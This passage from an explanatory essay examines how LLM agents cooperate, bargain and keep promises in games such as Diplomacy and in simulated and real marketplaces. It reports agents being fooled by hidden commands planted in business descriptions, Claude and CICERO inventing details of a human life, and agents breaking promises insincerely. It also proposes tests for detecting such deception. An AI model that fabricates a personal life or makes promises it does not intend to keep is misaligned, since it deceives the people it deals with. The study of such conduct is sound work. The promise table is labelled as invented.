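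A disposition may also disappear when a company updates its model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation (2026)* found that GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini. A business that chose the older model for its cooperative style could get a very different negotiator by upgrading. The study also separates models that value cooperation for its own sake from models that cooperate for later gains. A known last round helps tell them apart because it removes those gains.

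### The same games under different descriptions

If conduct reflects a stable disposition, it should not change much when only the description of a situation changes. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, described the same four games in six ways: in neutral terms, or as dealings between rival firms, companies shaping environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Each of four small language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten-round games against a copy of itself. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent the other one short sentence before every choice.

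| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.7% | 90.5% |
| Granite 3.3 | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 82.1% |

Cheap talk clearly raised the cooperation rate, but this need not mean that the models came to trust each other. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched between the two options every round, even in Harmony, where switching only lost them points. Across all games, agents changed their choice 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. Messages also raised cooperation by 19 percentage points in Harmony, nearly as much as the 23 in the prisoner's dilemma, although agents in Harmony have no incentive to defect. Much of the rise may therefore come from agents switching less often. The cooperative option was also called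 A in every game, so a model that settled on A because of its letter would look cooperative.

Lorè and colleagues averaged their cooperation rates over the six descriptions, so we can't tell from these rates whether "friends" cooperated more than "rival firms". The description did change how messages affected the steadiness of play. Each description had 16 comparisons, one for each combination of the four models and four games.

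| Description | Comparisons in which messages made play significantly steadier |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 16 |
| Rival firms | 13 of 16 |
| Environmental policy | 13 of 16 |
| Nations | 13 of 16 |
| Friends | 9 of 16 |
| Colleagues | 8 of 16 |

Messages made play significantly less steady in five comparisons, all involving friends or colleagues. The payoffs were the same under every description, so a finding about "nations" may not hold for "colleagues" even in the same game. Larger and newer models may be less sensitive to such wording.

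The study does not measure honesty. Its instructions prohibited agents from revealing their planned choice, so an obedient agent made no promise it could later break. A follow-up experiment showed that all four models responded to a message differently depending on what the partner had just done. Tests in which every partner is a stranger would not detect this.

### Agents that buy and sell for people

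Markets provide evidence from settings where lying is not part of the rules and both sides can gain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. A customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but the order has no value if it lacks anything the customer wanted. A customer who values a meal with outdoor seating at $20 gains $11 by buying it for $9, but loses the $9 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

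When the software supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, especially when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. An agent that accepts the first offer makes little use of its bargaining skill, so a high score in a two-player bargaining game could be a poor guide to how well it shops.

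The researchers also planted fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands in some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for them, while GPT-4o and two small open models often did. Since the researchers wrote the false claims, the experiment tests whether agents resist deception, not whether they would deceive customers. The agents did not learn from earlier dealings, so a dishonest business had no reputation to lose.

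Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them, with a budget of $100 each and without anyone approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals never took effect. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their representative. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at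 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Greater bargaining skill therefore led to better prices for ordinary goods too, and the people who got worse deals did not notice.

Instructions mattered less in this trial than in Diplomacy. Agents whose owners asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell items, and they did not pay significantly less when buying. They sold at higher prices, but mainly because their owners had set higher asking prices. A prompt urging attack in Diplomacy directly changes an agent's orders, whereas a hard bargainer still needs someone to accept its price. The trial could also have missed a moderate effect because it was small, and Vaccaro and colleagues found effects of warmth and dominance in their much larger tournament.

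One habit, inventing details of a human life, did appear in both Diplomacy and this market. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, an agent blamed its slow reply on being busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. CICERO's phone call with its girlfriend was a similar invention. Agents in the office market had no permission to lie, and the excuse brought no obvious advantage. The habit may therefore be common to programs that learn from human messages, rather than something encouraged by the rules of Diplomacy.

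### A more telling test

A better test would measure the three premises separately. The plan below uses Diplomacy, but any game in which players can make and break promises would work.

1. One agent plays with six people, who have agreed to play with programs but do not know which player is one.
2. Starting from the same saved positions, the agent plays some games with free messages, some with only formal proposals of moves, and some without sending anything. A few people face the same limits, so that silence does not give the program away.
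3. In half of the groups, players keep the same pseudonym over a series of games. In the other half, they get a new one each time. Some groups know which game is the last, while in others a random draw after each game decides whether the series continues.
4. All players privately enter their planned orders before the talks and again afterwards. Anyone who receives a promise notes which move they expect.
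5. The agent's instructions permit lying in some games, say nothing about it in others, and in the rest tell the agent that it represents a client who keeps promises.

Comparing free messages with formal proposals shows what persuasion adds to simple coordination. Comparing formal proposals with silence shows what coordination is worth. Such comparisons need many games. Diplodocus's standard error of 4 points over 50 games implies that its score varied by about 28 points from game to game. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs

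$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 28^2}{5^2} \approx 490 \text{ games}$$

Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 games. Using the same starting positions in each condition helps, because good positions then favour all conditions equally. If results from the same position have a correlation of 0.5, the number of games needed halves.

Silencing an agent may also change its own choices. In their team game, Hsing and colleagues let trained agents state their votes but not argue for them. With four trained agents in a team of five, cooperation fell from 98 to 50 percent. Four votes are already a majority, so failing to persuade the fifth member cannot explain the fall. Either the trained agents voted differently once they could not argue, or the figure includes an opposing team that did not cooperate. Researchers should therefore record the agent's planned moves in every condition.

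Researchers can check a language model's written plan by copying the agent when it makes a promise and having the copy submit its orders immediately, repeating this perhaps 20 times. If the copy gives the promised order 18 times, the agent was on course to keep its word, but if it does so only twice, the promise was probably insincere. The later plans, the final orders and the recipient's note help explain what went wrong with the other broken promises. The table shows invented results for two agents that each made 200 promises.

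| Why the promised move did not happen | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| The copies mostly gave other orders from the start | 5 | 30 |
| The agent changed its plan and had time to warn its partner, but did not | 5 | 12 |
| The agent changed its plan too late to warn anyone | 8 | 3 |
| The two players understood the promise differently | 10 | 3 |
| The order was invalid or contained a mistake | 22 | 2 |
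| **Total** | **50** | **50** |

Both agents broke 25 percent of their promises, but only 5 percent of X's promises were insincere or ended in a silent change of plan, compared with 21 percent of Y's. X needs help with its orders, while Y is a risky ally. If Y's 21 percent drops when players keep their pseudonyms from game to game, and rises again in a game they know is the last, Y keeps its word mainly to protect its reputation.

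Researchers could test whether conduct in a game predicts conduct elsewhere by giving the same models a second task. A dozen models could each run a small shop for real customers, where they could profit by breaking promises about delivery or quality. The researchers would refund any customer's losses. If the models that betray the most allies in Diplomacy also cheat the most customers, betrayal in the game would be a useful warning sign. With twelve models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be unlikely to be due to chance.
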